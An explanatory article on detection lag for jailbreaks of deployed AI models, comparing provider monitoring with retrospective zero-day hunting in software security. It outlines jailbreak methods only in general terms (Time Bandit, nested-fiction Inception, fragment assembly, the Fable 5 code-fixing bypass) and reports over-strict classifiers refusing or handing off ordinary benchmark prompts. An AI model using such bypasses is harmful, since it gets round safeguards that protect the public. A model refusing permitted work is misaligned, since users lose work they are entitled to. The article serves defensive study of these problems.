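# Detection lag and retrospective search for jailbreaks in deployed AI systems

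## What detection lag means for attacks on AI systems

Detection lag is the time between when someone uses an attack and when the defender identifies that use. For an attack on an AI model, the defender is usually the provider, the company that runs the model and can see, block or store its traffic. The lag is close to zero when an automated filter catches a malicious request on arrival. It can run to months when the attack is new, because the provider has to learn that such an attack exists and then search old conversations to find out who used it.

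### Models, safeguards and logs

A deployed model is one that a provider has made available to users, either through a chat application or through an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. The user sends a prompt and the model replies. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and add further safeguards in case the training fails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards and obtains output the provider meant to block. Many differently worded jailbreaks can use the same general method, or technique.

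Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic also wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, providers will keep encountering techniques they have not seen before.

One common safeguard is the safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads a request, a reply or both and decides whether to block or flag it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two of them. An input classifier screens every request, and an output classifier then screens the request and reply together. Each immediately blocks whatever it rates as harmful and logs the incident. The incident log holds only what a classifier caught,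 whereas a conversation log stores every prompt and reply, normally with the account and time. If both classifiers miss a jailbreak, the provider can find it later only in the conversation log, provided it kept one for long enough.

AI providers can block jailbreaks during a conversation and review conversations afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes doing both. A live classifier has to return a verdict while the user waits. The report notes that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they don't have the same limits on time and computing power. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on repairing safeguards that relies on the same difference. It assumes that a provider can detect a jailbroken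 reply after sending it but not while the model is producing it, perhaps because the reply streams straight to the user, the check is expensive, or a human has to do it.

Later review can reveal a new jailbreak technique if the content of a reply is recognizably harmful. If the review misses it, the conversation stays in the log, treated as ordinary traffic, until someone knows what to look for.

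### Four dates and three delays

For the provider, a jailbreak technique has four dates. First use is the day somebody first uses it to get blocked output from the deployed model. Recognition is the day the provider learns that the technique exists. The working block dates from the day the running service stops the technique. Identification of earlier uses is the day the provider finds, through a retrospective search of its records, conversations in which people used the technique before recognition.

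An outside researcher may know of a jailbreak technique well before the provider does. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers complained that developers often offer no clear route for reports to reach the right team, and that they had needed personal contacts to get attention. The time a report spends in the wrong inbox counts as time before recognition, because nobody able to act on it has read it.

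The date of the block is also hard to pin down. Anthropic said that a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but that putting it into production could take days more. The classifier stops no one until it is in production, and even then the block may be incomplete. For one technique reported against its Fable 5 model, Anthropic gave a block rate of over 99%, and accepted more false alarms on harmless coding requests in exchange.

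In a hypothetical case, somebody first uses a technique on day 0. The provider recognises it on day 90 and has a working block on day 104. On day 110 it searches its records and finds the earlier uses.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition delay | First use (day 0) | Recognition (day 90) | 90 days |
| Repair delay | Recognition (day 90) | Working block (day 104) | 14 days |
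| Tracing delay | Recognition (day 90) | Earlier uses identified (day 110) | 20 days |
| Detection lag of the technique | First use (day 0) | Earlier uses identified (day 110) | 110 days |

The repair delay and the tracing delay both start on day 90, so adding all three delays counts the overlapping days twice. The detection lag is 90 plus 20, or 110 days. The technique worked for 90 plus 14, or 104 days.

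Each use of the technique also has its own lag. If the search on day 110 finds a conversation from day 60, the lag for that conversation is 50 days. For a conversation from day 100, when the provider knew of the technique but had not yet blocked it, the lag is 10 days. If people used the technique at a steady rate until the block, the average date of use was day 52 and the average lag was 58 days. If most of the use had come in the last two weeks before the block, the average lag would be far shorter, although the lag for the technique as a whole would still be 110 days.

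Most of the delay in this example came from recognition. Halving the repair delay would have blocked the technique 7 days sooner, while halving the recognition delay would have blocked it 45 days sooner. Peng and colleagues treated timely identification and timely response as separate conditions for fast repair to succeed, and a provider that is very good at responding to attacks can still be bad at identifying them.

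### Comparing published figures

"Detection time" could mean the 90 days to recognition or the 110 days to the discovery of earlier uses, and an engineer might use it for the moment a live classifier takes to score a message. Two detection times are comparable only if they are measured between the same events.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report contains several figures that are easy to confuse. The 30 to 40 minutes refer to building a classifier. A separate estimate of 1 to 10 days is for what Anthropic called rapid response, which adjusts the classifiers without changing the overall system. More fundamental repairs could take weeks to months. Both figures are part of the repair delay and exclude any time before the company knew of the problem.

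The same document forecasts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 1 day out of every 5 to 10, or less. This share of days can't be converted into a delay, because one jailbreak that stays open for 60 days in a year produces the same share, about 16%, as twenty that stay open for 3 days each without overlap. In the first case, the provider has a serious problem with recognizing or repairing jailbreaks, while in the second the problem is how often its safeguards break.

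The public account of the Fable 5 bypass is too incomplete to calculate either a recognition delay or a tracing delay. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier against the technique, and access returned the next day. The repair therefore took about three weeks at most, and the suspension blocked the technique for most of that time. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could reproduce its results. But the account gives no date of first use and mentions no search for uses by anyone other than the Amazon researchers.

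The rating schemes now under discussion measure how dangerous a jailbreak is, so they would not supply the missing dates. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad that capability is, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily it can be found. The resulting scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Ferreira (2026) reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. A provider could complete such a rating without recording how long people had been using the technique.

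### Why the lag matters after the block

An effective block stops further use of a jailbreak technique, but users keep any harmful output they have already obtained. How much this matters depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues argued that fast repair may be inadequate where a single reply can directly cause substantial harm, and that it works better where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges.

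Anthropic's case for its 2025 safeguards relies on the second situation. It assumed that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a block within days would cut the project short. If a technique keeps working for 104 days, as in the invented timeline, such a person has nearly fifteen weeks to collect answers. Anthropic also acknowledged some uncertainty about whether a user could collect a workable plan quickly and carry it out without further help from the model. A retrospective search cannot undo the release of those answers, but the provider can use it to learn what the model disclosed and which cases deserve a report to the authorities.

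A second reason is that undetected attackers keep their accounts. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, but only if a person or system notices the requests. A user whose jailbreak triggered no detection still has an account in good standing on day 104 and can use it to look for the next technique. Clymer and colleagues count the time attackers lose to bans as part of the protection that safeguards provide, but bans provide none of that protection against uses that nobody identified.

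Detection lag can also make a provider's safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider knows of 1,000 jailbreak attempts in a quarter, and that 20 succeeded before an offline check caught them. The success rate appears to be 2%. A search for a newly recognised technique then finds 180 more successes. The rate for the same quarter and the same safeguards is now 200 out of 1,180, or about 17%.

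Tests before release do not protect against this error, because testers can only try attacks they know or can invent. Anthropic made about 10,000 test cases by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and reported that its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. This result is good evidence about those methods but has little bearing on techniques missing from the set.

An error of this kind can affect decisions about whether to keep a model available. Clymer and colleagues proposed feeding estimates of safeguard strength into a model that forecasts overall risk one month ahead, with the developer committing to correct the deployment within that month. They called the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice and reduce a rising risk. If noticing and blocking an attack took 104 days, a one-month forecast would be more than ten weeks too short.

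### What a measured delay leaves out

A real provider rarely knows day 0 of the invented timeline, the date a technique was first used. The earliest use it has found gives only the latest possible date for the first use, because older conversations may be gone or the search may have missed them. If the earliest confirmed use falls on day 0 but somebody used the technique 20 days before, the true recognition delay is 110 days instead of 90, and the true detection lag is 130 days instead of 110. Measured recognition delays are therefore minimums, provided that the earliest find is a real use of the technique and not a false alarm. The repair delay does not have this problem, since the provider can date both its start and its end from its own records.

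A larger distortion comes from techniques that the provider never recognises. They have no recognition date, so the provider can't include them in its average. For example, a provider might recognise six of ten techniques in use against its model, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and report a mean recognition delay of 35 days. If the other four are still in use and unrecognised after 300 days, counting them at 300 days each, the minimum possible, raises the mean to 141 days. Software security has the same problem with zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them.

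A model's age also limits how long a recognition delay its provider can have observed. After two months of deployment, no observed delay can exceed two months, however slow the monitoring is. Observed delays on a new model may be short only because there has not yet been time for long ones.

Public evidence doesn't show how many unrecognised techniques there are. Anthropic's forecast of 1 day in 5 to 10 covers only publicly known jailbreaks, defined as those an internet search readily finds. It separately considered that a malicious user might find a universal jailbreak alone or buy one on the black market. Anthropic thought both unlikely, because the attacker would have to be well ahead of all the bug-bounty hunters, other testers and people who post jailbreaks online. This argument is reasonable if attackers and honest researchers search in similar places. Peng and colleagues similarly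 wrote that monitoring helps most if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Where the methods differ, a private technique could stay in use for a long time without increasing the provider's published delays.

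## How software security finds earlier uses of an attack

An attack that nobody noticed may still have left a trace in stored records. When software security teams learn of a flaw in a program, they search the files and network traffic they have kept, and they sometimes find attacks that are months or years old.

### Zero-days and indicators of compromise

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software's maker did not intend, such as running commands on someone else's computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities usually get an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, which also gives the date of disclosure.

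Researchers define zero-day vulnerabilities differently. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before its public disclosure. Google's yearly count, in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), includes only vulnerabilities used maliciously before a patch was publicly available. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, includes any vulnerability without a public patch, even if nobody had used it in an attack.

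An indicator of compromise is a piece of evidence that points to an attack, such as the address of a server that attackers use, a line of text in a web request, or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one character produces a different one. Retrospective hunting means searching old records for an indicator that defenders have only just learned.

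### From disclosure to an earlier first use

A hunt begins when somebody discloses a flaw or catches an attack that uses it. Researchers often also publish a proof of concept, working code that demonstrates the exploit. According to *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), this code is available weeks before any detection rule for the same flaw, and it specifies the requests the exploit sends, the payload it carries and the operations it performs on the target machine. The paper's tool, Encore, converts such code into search rules that analysts would otherwise write by hand. Its rules detected exploits of 43 of 45 vulnerabilities. The rules for payloads and for activity on the target machine detected 12 of them without raising an alert on legitimate traffic.

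The time between a flaw's disclosure and the release of a signature, a fixed pattern used to detect attacks on it, varies considerably. *Security* (2018) compared disclosure dates with the dates on which signatures were added to a public collection for Snort, a program that checks network traffic against them. Many signatures were added on the day of disclosure, but a significant share came two weeks or more afterwards. Some were added more than a month before disclosure, which suggests that their writers knew of the flaw before the public did.

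Once analysts have a pattern for an attack, they can search old files for it. VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, keeps the files people submit and lets customers search them with YARA rules, which describe strings and other features of a file. According to VirusTotal's *Retrohunt* documentation, the collection holds more than 500 million files and a search takes two to three hours. The search covers the past 12 months for customers on the higher tier and 3 months for standard users. It returns at most 10,000 matches, and a rule that is too broad could fill much of that limit with harmless files. To catch such rules, customers can first test them on about a million files known to be harmless, which takes less than a minute. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Using Retrohunt* describes a similar function in Assemblyline, the Centre's own file-analysis system, for finding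 early versions of an attack with newer rules.

Running current rules over old data can miss old attacks. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a test in which Suricata, a program similar to Snort, checked a recording of botnet traffic from 2011 against 50,010 active rules. None produced an alert, although 475 of the rules were for botnets and their control servers and 853 were for trojans. The paper attributes this to maintainers retiring signatures for old threats as they add new ones. The test covered one recording of one botnet, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it is a good reason to write a rule for the specific attack under investigation.

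If the scan finds a match from before the disclosure, the date of the first known use moves earlier. In late September 2025, Google's analysts began tracking an extortion campaign against companies that used Oracle E-Business Suite, a package of business software. Charrier and colleagues reported that the attackers had exploited the software since at least 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and that there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. If that activity was part of the same attack, the attack began at least 30 days earlier. The victims' first warning was an email demanding money, which came well after the theft.

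### Eighteen zero-days in old download records

Bilge and Dumitras did the best-known study of this kind, using two sets of records from Symantec, the antivirus company where both worked. The antivirus telemetry listed 225 million detections on 9 million computers between December 2009 and August 2011, but only of threats for which Symantec already had a signature. The download records, which began in February 2008, covered every program file that consenting users had downloaded, whether harmless or malicious. They contained 32 billion reports about roughly 300 million files on 11 million computers. An AI provider's incident log resembles the telemetry, and its conversation log resembles the download records.

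The researchers started with disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software, and used Symantec's public threat descriptions to identify the malware that exploited each one. They collected the hashes of all files detected as that malware in Symantec's telemetry, then looked up those hashes in the download records. If any of these files had been downloaded before the vulnerability was disclosed, they classed the vulnerability as a zero-day and treated the earliest download as the start of the attack. A download shows that an attack took place, but not that it succeeded, because the records do not include whether the file ran.

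The search found 18 zero-days, 11 of which had no earlier public record of use in a zero-day attack. The Stuxnet worm used one of the 18, a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, against Iran's nuclear programme. Public databases dated the first exploit to 18 July 2010, the day after disclosure, but the download records contained a file exploiting the flaw from 13 February 2008, more than two years earlier.

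The attacks stayed hidden for between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of 8 months. Bilge and Dumitras reported a mean of 312 days, but the start and disclosure dates they list for the 18 vulnerabilities give a mean of about 360 days, so ten months to a year is a safer summary than their exact figure. They warned that the durations are minimums. Two of the attacks first appear on 5 and 13 February 2008, the month the download records begin, and may well have started earlier.

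These durations end at public disclosure, which Bilge and Dumitras used because they usually couldn't tell when a software maker had learned of a flaw. Finding the earlier attacks took longer. One of the 11 newly identified zero-days, a Windows flaw, became public in December 2008, 56 days after the first malicious file in the records. The study that identified it as a zero-day used data collected up to March 2012, more than three years after disclosure.

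The search also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported. Most involved polymorphic malware, which changes from copy to copy, so the hash in the telemetry did not match the one in the download records. Others arrived in documents such as PDFs, which the download records did not cover, or through websites. Some attacks were so narrowly targeted that they may not have reached any of the 11 million computers. Bilge and Dumitras still concluded from the 11 new finds that there might be more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought. They extrapolated loosely from a small sample, but an undercount is plausible given how many known cases the method missed.

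After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the vulnerability. The comparison is rough, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before the disclosure date and antivirus detections after it. But the number of distinct malicious files also rose, by a factor of 183 to 85,000. They thought other criminals had more likely adopted a proven exploit than the original attackers had repackaged theirs. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities had affected fewer than 1,000 computers each. Retrospective searches are therefore often for a few early cases, and the publicity that makes them possible can also lead to many later attacks.

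### Log4Shell

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used component that Java programs use to write logs. It affected versions 2.0-beta-9 to 2.14.1, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Log4j searched the text it logged for instructions and carried them out, including instructions to contact another server. An attacker could put one of these instructions in an ordinary web request and wait for the receiving server to log it.

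The instruction contained an opening marker followed by "jndi", the abbreviation for a Java service that looks up resources by name. Hardly any harmless web request would contain this string, so it made a good search pattern.

The Log4j flaw became public in a tweet on 9 December 2021 at 14:25 UTC. In *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, Graham-Cumming and Martinho reported that Cloudflare's systems had captured three earlier attempts, all within 40 minutes on 1 December. They described these as attempted exploitation or scanning and did not indicate that any succeeded. Cloudflare saw nothing more until nine minutes after the disclosure, when somebody tried the exploit on a gaming website. By 12 December, Cloudflare was blocking an average of 27,439 requests a minute.

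Cloudflare found earlier evidence of the attack as it kept searching. On 11 December, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the earliest evidence so far was from 04:36 UTC on 1 December, in a post quoted in The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021). The later account by Graham-Cumming and Martinho includes an attempt 38 minutes earlier, at 03:58. Cisco's researchers separately found attacks from 2 December. The Record concluded that security teams needed to search further back, since checking only the days after the announcement could miss the first attacks.

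Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, on 24 November, a week before the first attempts that Cloudflare found. The eight days between the first known attempt and the tweet are therefore not a recognition delay in the sense used for jailbreaks, because Apache already knew about the vulnerability, although most of the companies running Log4j did not.

The string became less reliable once defenders started blocking it. Attackers nested Log4j's instructions inside one another to assemble the keyword from pieces, so a simple search for the whole word failed. Graham-Cumming and Martinho wrote that such disguises were relatively rare for the first couple of days and then spread. They advised makers of web filters to treat any occurrence of the opening marker as suspicious, which would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. The plain string was probably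 more reliable for searching traffic from before the disclosure than traffic from a week after it, because the earliest attackers had no filter to avoid. A simple search could still have missed anyone who disguised the string before 9 December.

### What the published intervals measure

Published figures for hidden attacks range from days to years, largely because they measure different intervals.

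| Source | From | To | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilge and Dumitras | First malicious file in the records | Public disclosure of the flaw | Mean of 312 days, as published |
| Graham-Cumming and Martinho | First attempt in Cloudflare's traffic | Public disclosure of Log4Shell | 8 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery of the flaw | The flaw becoming publicly known | Mean of 6.9 years |
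| Mandiant, dwell time | Start of one intrusion | Detection of that intrusion | Median of 14 days |
| Mandiant, time to exploit | Release of a patch | First exploitation | Mean of −7 days |

The RAND figure is so large partly because it is measured from when a researcher finds the flaw, which may be long before anyone uses it against a target. Ablon and Bogart had data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, supplied by a group they called BUSBY. They estimated an average life of 2,521 days. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Over half of the vulnerabilities were still publicly unknown, but survival analysis, the statistical method they used, can account for cases that have not yet ended. Bilge and Dumitras could include only vulnerabilities that eventually became public, which leaves out the ones hidden longest.

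BUSBY's exploits are not a random sample of those in criminal use, and the group had strong reasons to keep them secret. The RAND data still give some idea of how rarely outsiders find the same flaws. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-day vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who look for flaws to exploit privately may use different methods and find different flaws than those who publish them.

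Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. It describes single break-ins, so it is closer to the lag of one use of a jailbreak than to the lag of a whole technique. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned company's investigations during 2025, puts the global median at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Only 32% of the intrusions began with an exploit, and many of those exploits would have used flaws that were already public. In 14% of cases, the intruder cut the dwell time short by telling the victim about the break-in, as is usual when criminals want a ransom. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean workers had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

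*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. This figure does not measure how long the software maker had known of the flaw or how long the attack went undetected.

Google's yearly figure counts exploited zero-days but does not measure how long they went undetected. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They cautioned that these numbers may change as investigators discover past incidents. They also thought the 14 cases they recorded in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, understated the true number, because few of these devices can run detection software. A low count for one type of product may just mean that defenders have few ways to detect attacks on it.

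### What the method needs

Retrospective hunting works best where different attackers have to leave similar traces. An exploit has to reach a particular mistake in a particular program, which limits how much an attacker can vary it. Log4Shell attackers could send requests from any address, place the instruction in many parts of a request and break up its letters, but the text still had to resolve to an instruction that Log4j would carry out. One well-chosen search pattern can therefore find attacks by unrelated people. A jailbreak does not have to reach a particular line of code, so it may leave no comparable trace.

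How much this helps an analyst depends on the pattern. A file hash finds only exact copies, so Bilge and Dumitras missed many polymorphic attacks. A pattern that describes the step the exploit requires can also find altered copies, although an attack on a variant of the patched flaw may need a new pattern. Some intrusions leave analysts little to match. Kutscher argued that static indicators are no longer sufficient when attackers change their servers quickly and use custom malware that exists only in memory. He recommended also looking for unusual behaviour, such as unauthorised access to edge devices.

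Old records also have to be kept long enough. By the dates in Bilge and Dumitras's study, if analysts had searched on the day each flaw became public, 90 days of records would have included the first known file for only 2 of the 18 attacks. A year of records would have included it for 11. For the other 7, the file appeared only in the longer history that Symantec had kept.

Mandiant's investigators ran into the same limit in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives intruders lasting access to a network. The intruders had been in the networks for an average of 393 days, but companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the records of how the intruders first got in no longer existed. Some intruders also erased logs on the machines they controlled. Mandiant advised companies to keep logs for longer and to send them immediately to a central store, so that a copy survives if an intruder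 wipes the original.

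## How new jailbreaks are noticed, and how long it has taken

Bilge and Dumitras began their search from the identifiers and public disclosure dates that most software flaws get. Few jailbreaks get either, so the public knows about their timing only from scattered cases in which a researcher, a government or an incident responder published some of the dates.

### Reports from researchers and bounty hunters

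The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies responsible and later publishes them, and it has handled a few jailbreaks the same way. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025) covers a technique called Time Bandit, which confused OpenAI's model about the historical period being discussed. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. When it published on 30 January 2025, it wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. OpenAI therefore took at most 45 days to mitigate it, unless it had already heard of the technique from someone else.

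Nobody has published a recognition delay for Time Bandit. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, so somebody could have been using the technique on it for up to seven months before the notification. A researcher's report gives the provider a recognition date and perhaps the date the researcher first tried the technique, but it can't show whether other people had found it earlier.

OpenAI might have been able to find Time Bandit without help. When CERT/CC's staff reproduced it, ChatGPT several times in a row removed their prompt with a notice that it broke the usage policies, then answered it anyway. Some filter was evidently already reacting to the technique, and a reviewer who compared the removed prompts with their replies could have seen that the model was still answering.

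One report can also set the recognition date for several companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. One of them, Inception, places a fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. If none of the companies already knew about the techniques, X's recognition delay was 33 days longer than Anthropic's because CERT/CC notified X later.

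CERT/CC published on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices. It wrote that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but its list includes a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. The list has no repair date for any company.

Some providers pay people to look for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its model Claude protected by new safety classifiers. *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that someone got through all eight levels of the challenge within six days. By the end, after about 3,700 hours of collective work and 300,000 messages, four participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. In an earlier trial,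 183 recruits had spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months without getting past all the safeguards.

The six days measure how long it took to find a jailbreak, not the recognition delay, because Anthropic was watching the challenge and participants wanted it to know when they had succeeded. Outside a contest, a bounty shortens the recognition delay only if an honest researcher finds the technique soon after an attacker does, and reports it to someone who reads the report. Anthropic has since opened a programme for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. These measures address the kind of complaint researchers made in AI Frontiers about reports that never reached the right team.

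### A jailbreak marked as resolved

Even a report that reaches the provider may not lead to a lasting fix. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article, described a researcher's complaint that Claude was still vulnerable to a jailbreak he had reported. In July, he and collaborators from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group had described findings that included seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He said he had told Anthropic about both and that the company had marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one of the two, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked.

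The claim comes from an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which iGuRu.gr links to. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, AInauten's short summary of the article, names the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. CERT/CC credits him with reporting both Time Bandit and Inception.

The delay was longer than the July date suggests, because CERT/CC had notified Anthropic of Inception on 6 March 2025. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) places the flotation in mid-November 2026. If Kuszmar's retest was sound, the technique still worked about 20 months after Anthropic was notified.

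This is one researcher's test of his own technique, and "resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. Anthropic also released several new models in those 20 months, so a block could have worked on the Claude of 2025 and failed to carry over to a later model. In that case, the technique was not continuously available. Kuszmar thought that even a basic blacklist would have caught prompts he had already submitted. That criticism is fair if the wording was identical, but a blacklist would do little against anyone who reworded the prompts.

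Kuszmar says Anthropic did not answer his messages about the problem, and the company does not appear to have replied in public. CERT/CC had no statement from it in April 2025. The repair delay can't be calculated because there is a recognition date for Anthropic and a later date on which the technique reportedly worked, but no date for a working block in between.

### Jailbreaks posted in public

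People also share jailbreaks on forums, in chat groups and on websites that collect prompts. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities behind them. Twenty-eight user accounts had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The researchers then tested the prompts on six models with questions on 13 forbidden subjects. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

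The 240 days measure how long a prompt had circulated, not how long the provider took to notice or fix it. The date of a post is the latest possible date for a technique's first use, since whoever posted it must have tried it first unless it was only a guess. The post doesn't show when the provider read it. OpenAI's staff could read the same forums as everyone else, though, so when a prompt still works after eight months in public, slow or incomplete repair seems a likelier explanation than ignorance. The models in the study are long out of date, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

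In 2025, Futurism reported that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University had tested a jailbreak technique discovered more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading models. Those models had therefore remained vulnerable to it for at least seven months.

0DIN, a bounty programme that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, tested its catalogue on successive Anthropic models and found that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop suggests that Anthropic's newer models and safeguards stop many old techniques. But 0DIN had to cut its Fable 5 tests short when Anthropic suspended access, and it expected the figure of 11 to rise. The counts can't be converted into delays without dates for each jailbreak, but they show that a new model can be vulnerable on its first day to techniques already catalogued.

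@IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される* (2026) relays a report of 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had got past the model's safeguards by combining several methods. One was to ask for harmless-looking fragments of a forbidden subject and assemble them elsewhere. No use in a real attack had been confirmed, and Anthropic had not commented in detail. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

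### Fable 5 and the export-control order

Anthropic learned about the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension from the US government. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

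The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But the company had seen a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed had led to the order. The report, by Amazon researchers, showed Fable 5 finding several software vulnerabilities and writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

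Officials also said that Anthropic had disregarded a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity by releasing Fable 5 before a planned government clearinghouse could review it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which drew on Axios reporting. One official accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could occur, though Anthropic had said openly at launch that jailbreaks were likely. The tip had reportedly come from Amazon and other technology companies. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

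Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped to establish bug bounties, denied that there had been a jailbreak. She told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the report. According to Techzine's account, testers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they then asked it to fix the code, it did, and it also wrote test scripts. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris wrote that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that removing this ability from a model would make it worse at repairing software. More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, arguing that other available models could find the same kinds of flaws.

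Anthropic assessed the danger similarly but still called the technique a bypass. Every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. But Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and the Amazon researchers had got past some of them.

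The technique still counts as a jailbreak, because Fable 5 had refused a closely related request. Moussouris's objection is strongest as a criticism of where Anthropic had set the limit. It also matters for any search of the records from those first three days, because programmers constantly ask models to fix their code, and most conversations that resembled the Amazon test would have been ordinary work.

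Nobody could use the technique on the public model before 9 June, and Anthropic knew of it by the evening of 12 June, so the recognition delay was at most about three days. Anthropic has not published the day it first heard of the technique. The short delay is weak evidence of how good Anthropic's monitoring was, since the model was only three days old and the warning came from outside the company.

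Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier in place. Anthropic may have had the classifier ready sooner, because the return also depended on the government lifting the controls, which it did on 30 June. The company reports the block rate of over 99% and says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong.

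When the new classifier stops a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives, and the safeguards were already strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, before the suspension, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the handover rate was 100%.

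### Attackers who did not report themselves

Unlike researchers, who have reasons to announce a jailbreak, attackers want to keep theirs secret, so the provider has to notice the activity itself or hear about it from someone else who has found traces of it.

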